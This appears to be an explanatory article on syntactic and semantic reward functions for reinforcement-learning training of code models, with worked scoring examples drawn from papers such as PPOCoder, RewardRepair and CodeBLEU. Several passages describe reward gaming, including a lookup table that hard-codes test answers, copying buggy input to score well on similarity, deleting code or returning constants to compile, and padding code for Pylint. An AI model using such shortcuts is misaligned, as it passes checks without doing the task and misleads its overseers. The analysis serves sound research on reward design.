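# Semantic and Syntactic Reward Functions for Training Code Models with Reinforcement Learning

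## What does it mean to reward a program's form or its behaviour?

Code models are language models that write or repair computer programs. They first learn by predicting the next piece of text in large collections of existing code. Many are then trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own programs and a scoring rule, called the reward function, gives each program a single number. That number is the only feedback the model gets at this stage about whether a program is good or bad.

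A syntactic reward depends only on the program's text or structure, such as whether it obeys the language's grammar or how closely it resembles a known correct answer, and is computed without running the program. A semantic reward depends on what the program does. Computing it usually means running the program on test inputs and checking the outputs, and occasionally means proving something about its behaviour.

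The terms "syntactic" and "semantic" come from the theory of programming languages, where syntax concerns which strings of characters are legal programs and semantics concerns what those programs compute. Papers on code models use both terms more loosely, especially "semantic", so readers who rely on the labels can easily mistake one kind of reward for the other.

### The training loop

Training uses a set of tasks, such as writing a function from a description or fixing a faulty program. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to each task. The answers differ because the model draws each token (a short unit of text, such as a name or an operator) at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Each complete answer is called a rollout. The reward function scores every rollout, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly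 to make the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely. The process repeats with the updated model and the next batch of tasks.

The reward has to be something a machine can compute, because training produces too many programs for people to mark by hand. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on language models from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a code-repair stage with 128 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task, which makes 2,048 repairs to score at every step. Training typically converged within 40 to 50 steps, so a run of that length scored about 80,000 to 100,000 repairs.

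Ordinary supervised training teaches a model to reproduce a correct answer token by token. Its error measure, the cross-entropy loss, is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights produces a small change in the loss, and the gradient shows how to adjust the weights. A compiler's result is not smooth, because a program either compiles or doesn't. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using the score only as a weight on the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, so the score can be any number. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PPOCoder, which relies on this property to include compiler results and structural comparisons in its reward.

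A raw score means little on its own. Passing half the tests may be a fine result on a hard task and a poor one on an easy task. Training algorithms therefore work with an advantage, the amount by which a rollout beat expectations. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm in PPOCoder, trains a second network, the critic, to supply the expectation. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops the critic and compares each rollout with the others from the same task. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO for its DeepSeek-Math model to make training cheaper, according to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The calculation is short:

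advantage = (score of the rollout − mean score of its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the policy writes four programs for one task, and the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. If one program passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful program gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the three failures gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If two had passed, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the good lines of a failed program lose probability along with the bad ones.

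Rare outcomes thus count for more. A single success among sixteen rollouts would earn +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, since questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails receive extra weight. But if all four programs fail or all four pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. (The standard deviation is then zero too, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) In its mathematics stage, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA report, removed problems that the model had solved every time or never during the last pass through the data. It let the unsolved ones back in with a probability of 10% and the solved ones with 1%.

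A reward is sparse when it is the same for nearly all rollouts, which often happens with tests on hard programming tasks. Switching algorithms does not solve this problem. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Execution* that both PPO and GRPO need scores that vary to determine the direction of the model's update.

Many training runs also use a KL penalty to discourage the policy from moving too far from a frozen copy of the model. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it grows as the two models' next-token probabilities diverge. Shojaee and colleagues estimate the divergence at each token as the difference between the two log-probabilities, multiply it by a coefficient and subtract the result from the reward. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models,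 explains that standard GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead.

The KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, matters for code because a model can satisfy a crude reward with degenerate programs. A very short, arbitrary program, for example, is easy to compile. Shojaee and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping PPOCoder from taking that shortcut while its compilation rate rose. But the penalty also limits what the model can discover. *AgentMath* omits it to encourage exploration, and *Nemotron-Cascade* sets its coefficient to zero.

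### Writing a program and repairing one

In code generation, the model starts from a description of what the program should do, a half-finished program, or the same program in another language. In program repair, it starts from faulty code and outputs a patch, a change that should remove the fault. *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2022) treats repair as a kind of translation from buggy code to correct code. Its system, RewardRepair, receives the faulty lines, ten lines of surrounding code, and a summary of the class that contains them.

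Repair is hard to reward because faulty code usually looks almost the same as correct code. Islam, Karkevandi and Najafirad (2024), in *Code Security Vulnerability Repair Using Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, observe that a security fix often adds only a line or two, such as a check for a null pointer. An output that leaves the vulnerability in place can therefore differ very little from the repaired version. Ye and colleagues found that repair models regularly return the buggy code unchanged because it is the most likely text.

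The same few basic terms describe both kinds of reward. The Python function body `return a if a > b else b`, which returns the larger of two numbers, illustrates most of them.

Parsing means reading the text according to the grammar of the language. A parser that succeeds builds a syntax tree, also called an abstract syntax tree or AST, which records how the parts of the program nest. For the line above, the top of the tree is a return statement, which contains a conditional expression with three parts: the comparison `a > b`, the value `a` and the value `b`. The tree does not record spacing or layout. If the text breaks the grammar, as when a bracket is missing, the parser reports an error and builds no tree.

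Compiling goes further and translates the program into a form that the machine can run. A compiler for Java or C++ also rejects undeclared names and values of the wrong type. Python doesn't detect most such errors until the program runs, so successful compilation guarantees less in Python.

A data-flow graph shows which variables are used to compute which others. For the lines `x = a + 1` and `y = x * b`, it has arrows from `a` to `x`, from `x` to `y`, and from `b` to `y`. The graph doesn't show what the program does to the values, such as adding 1 to `a`.

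A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. Ye and colleagues describe tests as an executable specification, since a machine can check a program against them without understanding what the program is for. A reference solution is a known correct program or human-written patch to compare an output with, though it is only one of many correct answers.

### Five answers to one small task

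In this example, the task is to return the larger of `a` and `b`. The reference solution is `return a if a > b else b`, which has eight tokens. One test expects 3 from the inputs 2 and 3, and the other expects 5 from the inputs 5 and 1. Three rules score each of five candidate answers. The first checks whether the candidate parses. The second counts how many of the eight reference tokens appear in it, ignoring order and matching each occurrence at most once. The third counts the tests it passes.

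| Candidate | Parses | Reference tokens present | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return max(a, b)` | yes | 3/8 | 2/2 |
| `return a if a < b else b` | yes | 7/8 | 0/2 |
| `return a if a > b else` | no | 7/8 | 0/2 (cannot run) |
| `return {(2, 3): 3, (5, 1): 5}[(a, b)]` | yes | 3/8 | 2/2 |
| `return a` | yes | 2/8 | 1/2 |

The call to `max` is correct but gets a low token score because it is written differently from the reference solution. Reversing the comparison in the reference changes only one of its eight tokens, but makes the program return the smaller number. Dropping the last token instead lowers the token score by the same amount and makes the program invalid.

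If the five candidates are one group of rollouts, the GRPO formula gives each candidate's advantage under each reward. With token count as the reward, the reversed comparison and the truncated line each get +1.21 and `max` gets −0.65, so training would make the two broken answers more likely and the correct one less likely. With tests as the reward, `max` gets +1.12 and the two broken answers each get −1.12. With parsing as the reward, the truncated line gets −2.0 and the other four, including the reversed comparison, each get +0.5.

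The fourth candidate is a lookup table that stores the two test answers and fails on any other pair of numbers. All three rules give it the same score as `max`, the best answer. In program repair, a patch that passes the available tests but is wrong on other inputs is called an overfitting patch. The last candidate does not use `b`, but it still scores half on the tests because the larger number comes first in one of the two cases.

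Two tests and a token count are easy to game. The APPS collection of programming problems, which Shojaee and colleagues used, has an average of 21 tests per problem, and more thorough similarity measures compare syntax trees and data flow as well as tokens. More tests would expose `return a` at once, but the lookup table would still pass if the model could find out the expected answers and add them.

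In real code, too, an incorrect program can be closer to the reference than a correct one. Ye and colleagues give an example from Defects4J, a benchmark of bugs from Java projects. The human patch for the bug Math-11 replaced `-dim / 2` with `-0.5 * dim`. One generated patch, `-d * dim`, could not compile because the variable `d` does not exist. Another, `-dim / 2d`, is an equally valid fix in Java. The cross-entropy loss, where lower means closer to the human patch, was 0.1157 for the patch that could not compile and 0.4224 for the correct one. Cross-entropy is a supervised loss, not a reward, but a reward for matching the human patch token by token would also favour the patch that could not compile.

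### One word, several meanings

RewardRepair has a "syntactic" training phase, which uses the token-level loss, and a "semantic" one, which compiles each patch and runs tests on it. This is close to how programming-language theory uses the terms. In PPOCoder, Shojaee and colleagues instead call the share of matching syntax-tree fragments a "syntactic" score and the share of matching data-flow edges a "semantic" one. They calculate both by comparing the generated program with a reference, without running either program.

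Islam and colleagues divide syntactic from semantic rewards in yet another way. Their "syntactic" reward is CodeBLEU, a weighted combination of token, syntax-tree and data-flow matches. Their "semantic" reward is BERTScore, which uses a language model to turn each token into a vector, called an embedding, and measures how closely the vectors of two texts point in the same direction. The data-flow match, which is classed as semantic in PPOCoder, is therefore part of the syntactic reward here.

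A sister project called SecRepair is harder to classify. The abstract of *LLM-Powered Code Vulnerability Repair with Reinforcement Learning and Semantic Reward* (Islam, Khoury and colleagues, 2024) ties the "semantic reward" to generating the code comments that explain a fix. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, instead lists SecRepair as scoring patches against a reference with CodeBLEU and BERTScore. On either account, the word "semantic" in the title does not indicate that anyone ran the repaired code.

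*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes SeCuRepair, whose "semantics-aware" reward adds up matches on text, syntax tree, data flow and control flow (the order in which statements can run). *Nemotron-Cascade* defines "semantic similarity" as the probability that a language model answers yes when it compares a patch with the reference.

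| Work | What "semantic" refers to | Does the program run? | Class by what it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, RewardRepair | Compiling the patch and running tests | Yes | Execution reward, plus a validity reward for compiling |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Share of unit tests passed | Yes | Execution reward |
| Shojaee and colleagues, PPOCoder | Share of reference data-flow edges matched | No | Similarity reward |
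| Islam and colleagues, SecureCode | Closeness of token embeddings | No | Similarity reward |
| *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* | Text, tree, data-flow and control-flow matches together | No | Similarity reward |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | A language model's rating of patch against reference | No | Judge reward |

The meaning of "syntactic" also varies, though less. Ouyang and colleagues use "syntactic similarity" for overlap between short runs of tokens and "structural similarity" for comparisons of trees, whereas PPOCoder's syntactic score compares trees.

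### Sorting rewards by what they check

The last column of the table classifies rewards by what the scoring procedure examines rather than by the papers' own labels. Syntactic rewards come in two kinds. A validity reward depends on whether the code parses, compiles or satisfies a static checker, a tool that searches source code for defects without running it. A similarity reward measures how close the code is to a reference solution in tokens, syntax tree or data flow. Semantic rewards also come in two kinds. An execution reward depends on what happens when the program runs, usually against unit tests. A proof reward depends on whether a verifier, a tool that checks mathematical arguments about programs, proves that the code meets a formal specification. Such a proof can cover inputs that no test tried. A judge reward falls outside both groups. It is the score given by a language model that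 reads the code, without running it, and estimates whether it is right.

Rewards can also be grouped by source, as Masud and colleagues do. They put compiling and testing together under "execution" because both results come from a deterministic tool rather than a learned model. That grouping suits an engineer who wants to know how far to trust a signal, but it blurs the distinction between form and behaviour, since a program with a reversed comparison still compiles. In PPOCoder, for example, the compiler term is based on test results where tests exist and only on compilation where they do not. Code completion and the main translation benchmark had no unit tests, so no part of the "execution-based" reward on those tasks depended on running the program.

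Type checks are the hardest case to classify because they do establish something about a program's behaviour. When a type checker accepts a program, it rules out certain failures at run time, such as an attempt to divide a number by a piece of text. One could fairly call that a small proof, but it is the same proof for every task. The reversed comparison and `return a` are both well typed, and both are wrong answers. Type checks therefore count as validity rewards, and the term proof reward applies only where the specification describes the task in hand. Pylint, the static checker for Python that Ouyang and colleagues use, also provides a validity reward. It reports undefined names, unreachable code, unused imports and lapses of style, some of which affect behaviour at run time, but it is not given a description of what the program should compute.

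Data-flow match is a similarity reward, because it is computed from the program's text and needs a reference solution. There is a reasonable case that it also captures meaning. Shojaee and colleagues reason that a program's meaning is closely related to the dependencies between its variables, and a patch that takes a value from the wrong variable is often wrong. But the score does not depend on which operators the program uses. Changing `>` to `<` in the reference solution leaves the data-flow graph unchanged, so the resulting program would earn a perfect match despite failing both tests. The embedding score of Islam and colleagues is also a similarity reward, although Masud and colleagues note that it depends on the model that supplies the vectors as well.

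Rewards from a language model acting as a judge are hard to classify as syntactic or semantic. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used a model with 120 billion parameters to grade its repairs, because most of the tasks had no environment for running the code. Such a grader sees only the text, as a similarity measure does, but it judges whether the repair works. A good grader might recognise `max(a, b)` as correct and the lookup table as a cheat, which the three rules in the example could not do, but a poor one might get both wrong, and the program would not be run to correct it. Counting the grader's scores as either syntactic or semantic would distort any comparison between the two.

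## How is the form of a program scored?

The weakest syntactic reward only checks that there is some code to score. A model's output usually contains other text, such as an explanation, so a short script extracts the code, for example by looking for the markers that the prompt requires around it. Ouyang and colleagues give 1 if the extracted text is not empty and 0 otherwise, and call this a format reward. In their training runs, almost every rollout soon earned the full score, so the policy had little more to learn from this reward.

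### Parsing, compiling and static checks

A parse reward is 1 if the parser builds a syntax tree and 0 if it reports an error. For Python, one call to the standard library function `ast.parse` is enough. The check detects a missing bracket, wrong indentation or an incomplete line, and it works on a single function without the rest of its project. It does not detect a misspelt variable name, which the grammar allows.

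Compiling detects more errors, at least in languages that check names and types before the program runs. On tasks without tests, Shojaee and colleagues give +1 for code that compiles and −1 for code that doesn't. A compiler also needs the libraries and other files that the code refers to, so a correct function cut from a large C project will often fail to compile on its own.

A static checker can give a grade instead of a pass or fail. Pylint rates Python code from 0 to 10, and Ouyang and colleagues convert the rating to a reward:

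static-check reward = Pylint score ÷ 10, computed only if the code parses

Pylint sorts its findings into fatal problems, errors, warnings, convention violations and refactoring suggestions. By default, it counts each error five times and every other finding once, divides the sum by the number of statements, multiplies by ten and subtracts the result from 10, with a floor of zero. Any fatal problem makes the score zero. In a program of ten statements, one undefined name lowers the score from 10 to 5, and the reward from 1 to 0.5. Five unused imports have the same effect, although only the undefined name would stop the program from working. In a program of fifty statements, the same undefined name lowers the reward by only 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues keep the version of Pylint and its rules fixed, since a change in either would alter the reward during training.

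Other checkers look for security weaknesses. *SynthFix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes in its reward a score from Semgrep, a scanner that compares code with patterns typical of known vulnerabilities. A patch earns this score when Semgrep no longer finds the pattern. Semgrep can detect a database query built unsafely from user input, which a compiler would accept, but only if someone has written a pattern for it.

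### Matching the text of a reference solution

None of these checks depends on the task, so the same valid program could earn full marks on every task in the training set. A similarity reward does depend on the task, because it compares the program with a reference solution, which each training example must include.

Suppose the reference is `x = a + b` followed by `return x`. One candidate has the same first line but returns `a`, which is wrong. Another replaces `x` with `s` in both lines and is correct.

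The simplest comparison uses `difflib`, a module in Python's standard library. It finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, searches the remaining pieces on either side in the same way, and adds up the lengths of the runs:

difflib ratio = 2 × matched characters ÷ total characters in both texts

The reference and both candidates each have 18 characters, counting spaces and the line break. The wrong candidate differs only in its last character, so 17 characters match and the ratio is 34 ÷ 36 = 0.944. The correct candidate differs in two characters, so 16 match and the ratio is 32 ÷ 36 = 0.889. SWE-RL, a 2025 method for training models to repair software, uses this ratio as its reward.

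BLEU, a measure that researchers introduced in 2002 to evaluate machine translation, compares tokens instead of characters. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the candidate's single tokens that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its pairs of adjacent tokens, and so on up to runs of four. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. BP is a brevity penalty, which keeps a very short candidate from scoring well on the few tokens it contains. It equals 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate.

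All three programs in the example have seven tokens, so BP is e⁰ = 1. For the wrong candidate, the four shares are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. Their product is 3/7, and its fourth root is 0.81. For the correct candidate, the shares are 5/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, which multiply to 1/7 and give 0.61. Like `difflib`, BLEU scores the wrong program higher, but by a wider margin. Because the formula multiplies the shares, it also gives zero if no run of four tokens matches, unless the software smooths the counts. Short code can easily lack such a match.

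Ouyang and colleagues use a cosine similarity. They list all runs of one, two and three tokens and turn each program into a vector with one number per run. The number rises with how often the run occurs in the program and falls with how common it is across programs, a scheme known as TF-IDF. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The score is 1 when the two programs' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when the programs share no runs. The vector does not record where in the program a run occurs, so moving a whole statement changes the score only slightly.

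### Matching syntax trees and data flow

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, set out to correct the kind of misordering in this example. They created CodeBLEU to evaluate finished models, and others later adopted it as a reward. It has four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax-tree match + δ × data-flow match

The weighted version of BLEU looks only at single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as `return`, five times the weight of other tokens. The two remaining parts are shares of the reference:

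syntax-tree match = matched reference subtrees ÷ all reference subtrees

data-flow match = matched reference data-flow edges ÷ all reference data-flow edges

A subtree is a node of the syntax tree together with everything below it. Leaves hold names, so Ren and colleagues first remove the leaves of both trees to compare structure alone. Both candidates in the example have the same structure as the reference, so both score 1.

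For the data-flow match, the program builds the two graphs, renames the variables in each by order of appearance (`var_0`, `var_1` and so on) and counts the edges that agree. The renaming step, which *Out of the BLEU* (2022) also describes, makes the choice of names irrelevant. The reference has three edges, from `a` to `x`, from `b` to `x` and from `x` to the returned value. The wrong candidate has the first two, but its returned value comes from `a`, so it scores 2/3. The correct candidate matches all three. (CodeBLEU also lists variables that have no source, such as parameters, which this count leaves out.)

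| Score | Returns the wrong variable | Correct, with a new name |
|---|---|---|
| difflib ratio | 0.944 | 0.889 |
| BLEU | 0.809 | 0.615 |
| Weighted BLEU | 0.909 | 0.818 |
| Syntax-tree match | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Data-flow match | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.846 | 0.858 |
| CodeBLEU, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.838 | 0.943 |

With equal weights, the correct program scores only slightly higher. Ren and colleagues recommend the weights in the last row, after comparing several settings with ten programmers' ratings of the output of different systems. The correlation with those ratings was between 0.975 and 0.981 on their three tasks, but each correlation was calculated from the average scores of only three or four systems. CodeBLEU may therefore be good at ranking models, but these correlations don't test whether it can rank individual answers to the same task, which a reward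 has to do.

The results for code repair also differed from the rest. Checking whether the output was identical to the human fix had a correlation of 0.999 with the ratings, compared with 0.979 for CodeBLEU with equal weights. Ren and colleagues explain that the small bugs in their data usually had only one obvious fix. They also suggest that many of the bugs were wrong names or keywords, which would explain why the keyword-weighted score did better on this task than the syntax-tree match.

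Another of their examples shows how lenient the measure is with broken code. A Java method converts its return value to the wrong type, uses a wrong variable name, has `0.0` in place of `0`, and lacks its closing brace, so a compiler would reject it. It still matches 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees and 2 of its 3 data-flow edges, and gets a CodeBLEU score of 69.7 out of 100 with equal weights. The method can still be compared this way because the parser, Tree-sitter, builds a partial tree even when the code contains errors.

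The subtree and data-flow scores, which PPOCoder also uses, are the fraction of items in the reference that the candidate matches, so adding unnecessary code doesn't lower them. BLEU divides the number of matches by the number of items in the candidate, so extra tokens lower it.

Ouyang and colleagues compare trees more coarsely. For each tree, they list the number of nodes of each type, the number of times each parent type is paired with each child type, and the tree's depth. The cosine between the two trees' lists gives a structural score, which makes up 70% of their similarity reward, and the token cosine makes up the other 30%.

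*SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) adds a comparison of control-flow graphs, in which the nodes are statements and the edges show which statement can run after which. Counting the edits needed to turn one graph into the other would measure the distance between them exactly, but it takes too long during training, so *SeCuRepair* uses a faster approximation, the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel. The kernel repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels, then compares how often each label occurs in the two graphs. The full reward is the mean of the BLEU, tree, data-flow and control-flow scores, or zero if the patch doesn't parse.

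### Comparing embeddings

All of the scores above count exact matches between tokens, subtrees or edges. BERTScore, which Islam and colleagues use as their "semantic" reward, allows partial matches between tokens. Each token's embedding depends on the surrounding code, and the method pairs every reference token with the candidate token whose embedding is most similar:

BERTScore recall = sum of each reference token's highest cosine with any candidate token ÷ number of reference tokens

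The usual form of BERTScore also runs the calculation in the other direction, from the candidate's tokens to the reference's, and combines the two results into an F1 score. Renaming a variable would probably lower this score less than it lowers BLEU, because the new name appears in the same context as the old one. Reversing a comparison might also lower it only a little, for the same reason.

Islam and colleagues describe their comparison inconsistently. Their formula uses the reference patch, but elsewhere they describe the score as the similarity between the repair and the original vulnerable code. If the second description were correct, a model could earn a perfect score by returning its input unchanged. The CodeBLEU part of their reward compares only the repaired lines with those of the reference.

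### RLCF: a compiler and a learned comparison

*Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole and colleagues, 2023) combines a compiler with a neural network trained to compare programs. The method, RLCF (Reinforcement Learning with Coordinated Feedback), is applied after a model's initial training and before any training for a particular task. The policy is given a Java program up to some point in a method and writes the rest of that method. The original ending serves as the reference, so no tests are needed.

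The model writes the whole method before it is scored, because most compilers cannot process a program token by token. The method then goes through the compiler and a set of static checks, including a search for unused variables and ErrorProne, a tool that finds common Java mistakes. If the code fails, the training program cuts it off after the first error and gives a reward of −1 at that point. For example, if the model calls `append` on an object that has no such method, the code is cut off at that call and the rest is left out of the update. The actual mistake can't come after that call, but it may come before it, where the model chose the wrong type for the object.

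If the code passes, the reward comes from the second network, the discriminator. It uses CodeBERT, a language model for code, to read the prompt with the policy's method and then the prompt with the reference. It gives each method a number that is higher the more likely it seems to be the original:

reward = tanh(number for the policy's method − number for the reference)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the discriminator gives the policy's method 0.2 and the reference 1.0, the reward is tanh(−0.8) = −0.66, which is still better than the −1 for failing to compile. If the discriminator can't distinguish the two, the reward is 0. Jain and colleagues train the discriminator to distinguish the model's programs from the originals before reinforcement learning begins. They also tried updating it alongside the policy but found no clear benefit.

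The compiler feedback in RLCF is a validity reward. The discriminator is closer to a judge reward than to a similarity reward, because it evaluates the code instead of counting matches. But it learns to recognise where a program came from, not whether the program is correct.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on MBJP, a set of basic Java problems with three tests each. After RLCF, CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, solved 6.3% of the problems at the first attempt, up from 4.2%. The smaller CodeGen model rose from 4.5% to 5.1%. When they trained CodeGen with CodeRL, an earlier method, and rewarded it only for compiling, its compilation rate rose from 61% to 72% but the share of problems it solved fell to 3.6%. The comparison supports adding the discriminator, although the two methods also differ in other ways. For CodeGen, ordinary supervised training on Java code did slightly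 better than RLCF at the first attempt (5.2% against 5.1%) but worse with ten attempts (8.9% against 10.2%).

### Why designers choose these rewards

Most of these scores take little time to compute. Ouyang and colleagues measured 29.3 seconds per rollout with tests as the reward and 26.5 seconds with Pylint. The difference is modest, presumably because generating the code takes most of the time. Adding the format, parse, Pylint and similarity rewards to the tests brought the time to 30.3 seconds. Compiling can take longer. Jain and colleagues found that analysing the code slowed training, and they used only standalone programs without outside dependencies.

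| Score | Needs besides the candidate | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A script | 0 or 1 |
| Parsing | A parser | 0 or 1 |
| Compiling | A compiler and all dependencies | −1 or +1 |
| Pylint | The checker and a fixed set of rules | 0 to 1 |
| difflib, BLEU, n-gram cosine | A reference solution | 0 to 1 |
| Syntax-tree and data-flow match | A reference solution and a parser | 0 to 1 |
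| BERTScore | A reference solution and a language model | Up to 1 |
| RLCF | A reference solution, a compiler and a trained discriminator | −1 to 1 |

Many of the scores are also graded, so when every rollout for a hard task fails its tests, `difflib` or CodeBLEU will usually still rank some failures above others. Shojaee and colleagues added their tree and data-flow terms because they considered the compiler's signal too sparse on its own. Low scores may not mean much, however. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that setting text-similarity rewards below 0.5 to zero helped filter out noise.

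Tests are often missing. Yang and colleagues point out that collections of real vulnerabilities usually lack both tests and the environment needed to build the software. But a project's history supplies many pairs of faulty and corrected code, and the corrected code can serve as the reference even if nobody wrote a test for the fault. Masud and colleagues recommend similarity rewards for vulnerability repair when no execution signal is available.

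Finally, text and tree comparisons work on fragments that could not run by themselves. In one of PPOCoder's tasks, the model fills in the last 25 tokens of a Python method, and the vulnerability datasets that Yang and colleagues use consist of single functions taken from larger projects. Running such a function would require rebuilding the program around it, but comparing it with its corrected version requires only the text of both.

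## What goes wrong when only form is rewarded?

Most bugs have more than one correct fix, but a similarity reward usually compares a patch with only one of them. A broken patch can therefore score higher than a working one, as with Math-11, the Java bug mentioned earlier.

### Correct code that looks wrong

The faulty line helps to calculate the density of a normal distribution in several dimensions. It raises 2π to the power `-dim / 2`, where `dim` is the number of dimensions. Both `-dim` and 2 are integers, so Java drops the fraction from the result. This makes the exponent wrong when the number of dimensions is odd. In three dimensions, for example, it is −1 instead of −1.5, and the power comes out as 0.159 instead of 0.063. The patch `-dim / 2d` fixes this just as the human patch, `-0.5 * dim`, does, because the `d` makes the 2 a floating-point number.

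The broken patch, `-d * dim`, uses an undefined variable but had a lower loss than the correct patch (0.1157 against 0.4224). Ye and colleagues explain the difference by comparing each patch with the human one, token by token. The broken patch differs only in having `d` in place of `0.5`, while the correct patch differs in three tokens, with `dim` in place of `0.5`, `/` in place of `*`, and `2d` in place of `dim`.

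BLEU, used as a reward, would have the same defect as this supervised loss. The whole line has 17 tokens in every version, and the formula gives these scores against the human patch:

| Exponent | Does it work? | Tokens that differ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-d * dim` | No, it doesn't compile | 1 | 0.828 |
| `-dim / 2d` | Yes | 3 | 0.730 |
| `-dim / 2` (the bug, unchanged) | Only for even dimensions | 3 | 0.730 |

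The correct repair scores no higher than the original bug. If these three outputs were a group of rollouts, GRPO would give the broken patch, with its missing variable, an advantage of +1.41 and the other two −0.71 each. Training would make that patch more likely and the correct repair less likely.

Ye and colleagues compare this to a known problem in machine translation called overcorrection, in which training penalises acceptable synonyms because they aren't the words in the reference. Comparing each output with several references and keeping the best score would help. That is possible for the APPS programming problems, which have 23 Python solutions each on average, but a bug in a project's history usually has only one recorded fix.

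### High scores for little or no work

In program repair, the easiest way to produce code that resembles the reference fix is to return the faulty code unchanged. Suppose a function has 200 tokens and the human fix changes one of them. Returning the faulty function unchanged gives a BLEU score of 0.987, while a correct fix that changes three adjacent tokens elsewhere in the function would score about 0.965. A policy that can't reliably predict the human fix could therefore get a higher reward by copying its input than by attempting a repair. RewardRepair gives such copies a negative reward for this reason.

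Copying can also score well in translation between similar programming languages. Shojaee and colleagues included a baseline that returns the source program as its own translation. From C# to Java, the copies scored 71.61 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, compared with 85.77 for PPOCoder, although only 13% of the copies compiled. From C++ to C, copying scored almost as high as PPOCoder (63.94 compared with 64.21), but only 4.62% of the copies compiled, compared with 79.03% of PPOCoder's translations. This second comparison is rough because the dataset has few C programs.

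A validity reward blocks most of these copies in translation. In repair it often doesn't, since buggy code usually compiles. It also allows other shortcuts, because the program doesn't have to resemble anything:

- Deleting code. If a function calls something that doesn't exist, removing the call lets it compile. Removing an unsafe database query also removes the pattern that a security scanner such as Semgrep looks for, along with whatever the query was for.
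- Returning a constant. A Java method that should compute an integer will compile if its whole body is `return 0;`.
- Polishing style. Removing unused imports raises the Pylint reward without changing any result. Padding a faulty program with harmless statements works too, because Pylint divides by the number of statements.

The way the scores work makes these shortcuts possible, but a policy won't necessarily find them. The CodeGen model described earlier, which was rewarded only for compiling, may have learned one, since its compilation rate rose while the share of problems it solved fell. Other causes could have produced the same result.

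### What a higher compilation rate means

Shojaee and colleagues (2023) used code completion for an early test of whether training on form leads to trivial code. They collected 50,000 Python methods that compiled, each at least 64 tokens long, and used 40,000 for training and 5,000 for the final test. The model, a 220-million-parameter version of CodeT5, had to fill in the last 25 tokens of each method. There were no unit tests, so the reward combined the compiler's result, the tree and data-flow matches, and the KL penalty.

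| Measure | CodeT5 before | After PPOCoder training |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 52.14% | 97.68% |
| Identical to the original | 42.61% | 42.63% |
| Edit similarity to the original | 68.54 | 69.22 |

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the model was not just writing arbitrary code that compiles easily, because its output stayed as close to the originals as before. The edit similarity scores support this conclusion. Edit similarity falls as more single-character changes are needed to turn the output into the original, so it would probably have dropped if the model had started to end every method with `return None`.

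But the figures don't show whether the new code was correct. The increase in exact matches amounts to one method out of 5,000. Because all the originals compile, subtracting the second row from the first gives the share of completions that compiled but differed from the original, which rose from 9.5% to 55.1%. Some of these completions may be correct code written another way, but without tests nobody can tell how many. Excluding exact matches, the average similarity was about 45 before training and 46 after it, so the newly valid endings were hardly closer to the originals than the broken ones had been. The compilation check used Python's `py_compile`, which would accept an ending that used an undefined variable.

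Another experiment in the same paper did measure correctness. Shojaee and colleagues trained models to translate between C++, Java and Python, again without tests in the reward, and evaluated them on functions from the TransCoder benchmark that have tests, leaving out any that overlapped with the training data.

| Result | CodeT5 before | After PPOCoder training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31.9% | 56.3% |
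| Compilation error | 43.2% | 13.3% |
| Run-time error | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| Failed a test | 9.95% | 13.4% |
| Timed out | 4.05% | 5.6% |

Compilation errors fell by 29.9 percentage points and correct translations rose by 24.4, so most of the additional programs that compiled also seem to have been correct. This is good evidence that syntactic rewards teach a model more than how to satisfy the compiler. The benefit varied by language. In translations from Python to C++, compilation errors fell by 26.4 points, but correct translations rose by only 12.9, and failed tests rose by almost as much (12.1). The models also made a great many compilation errors to begin with, so compiler feedback had plenty of room to help.

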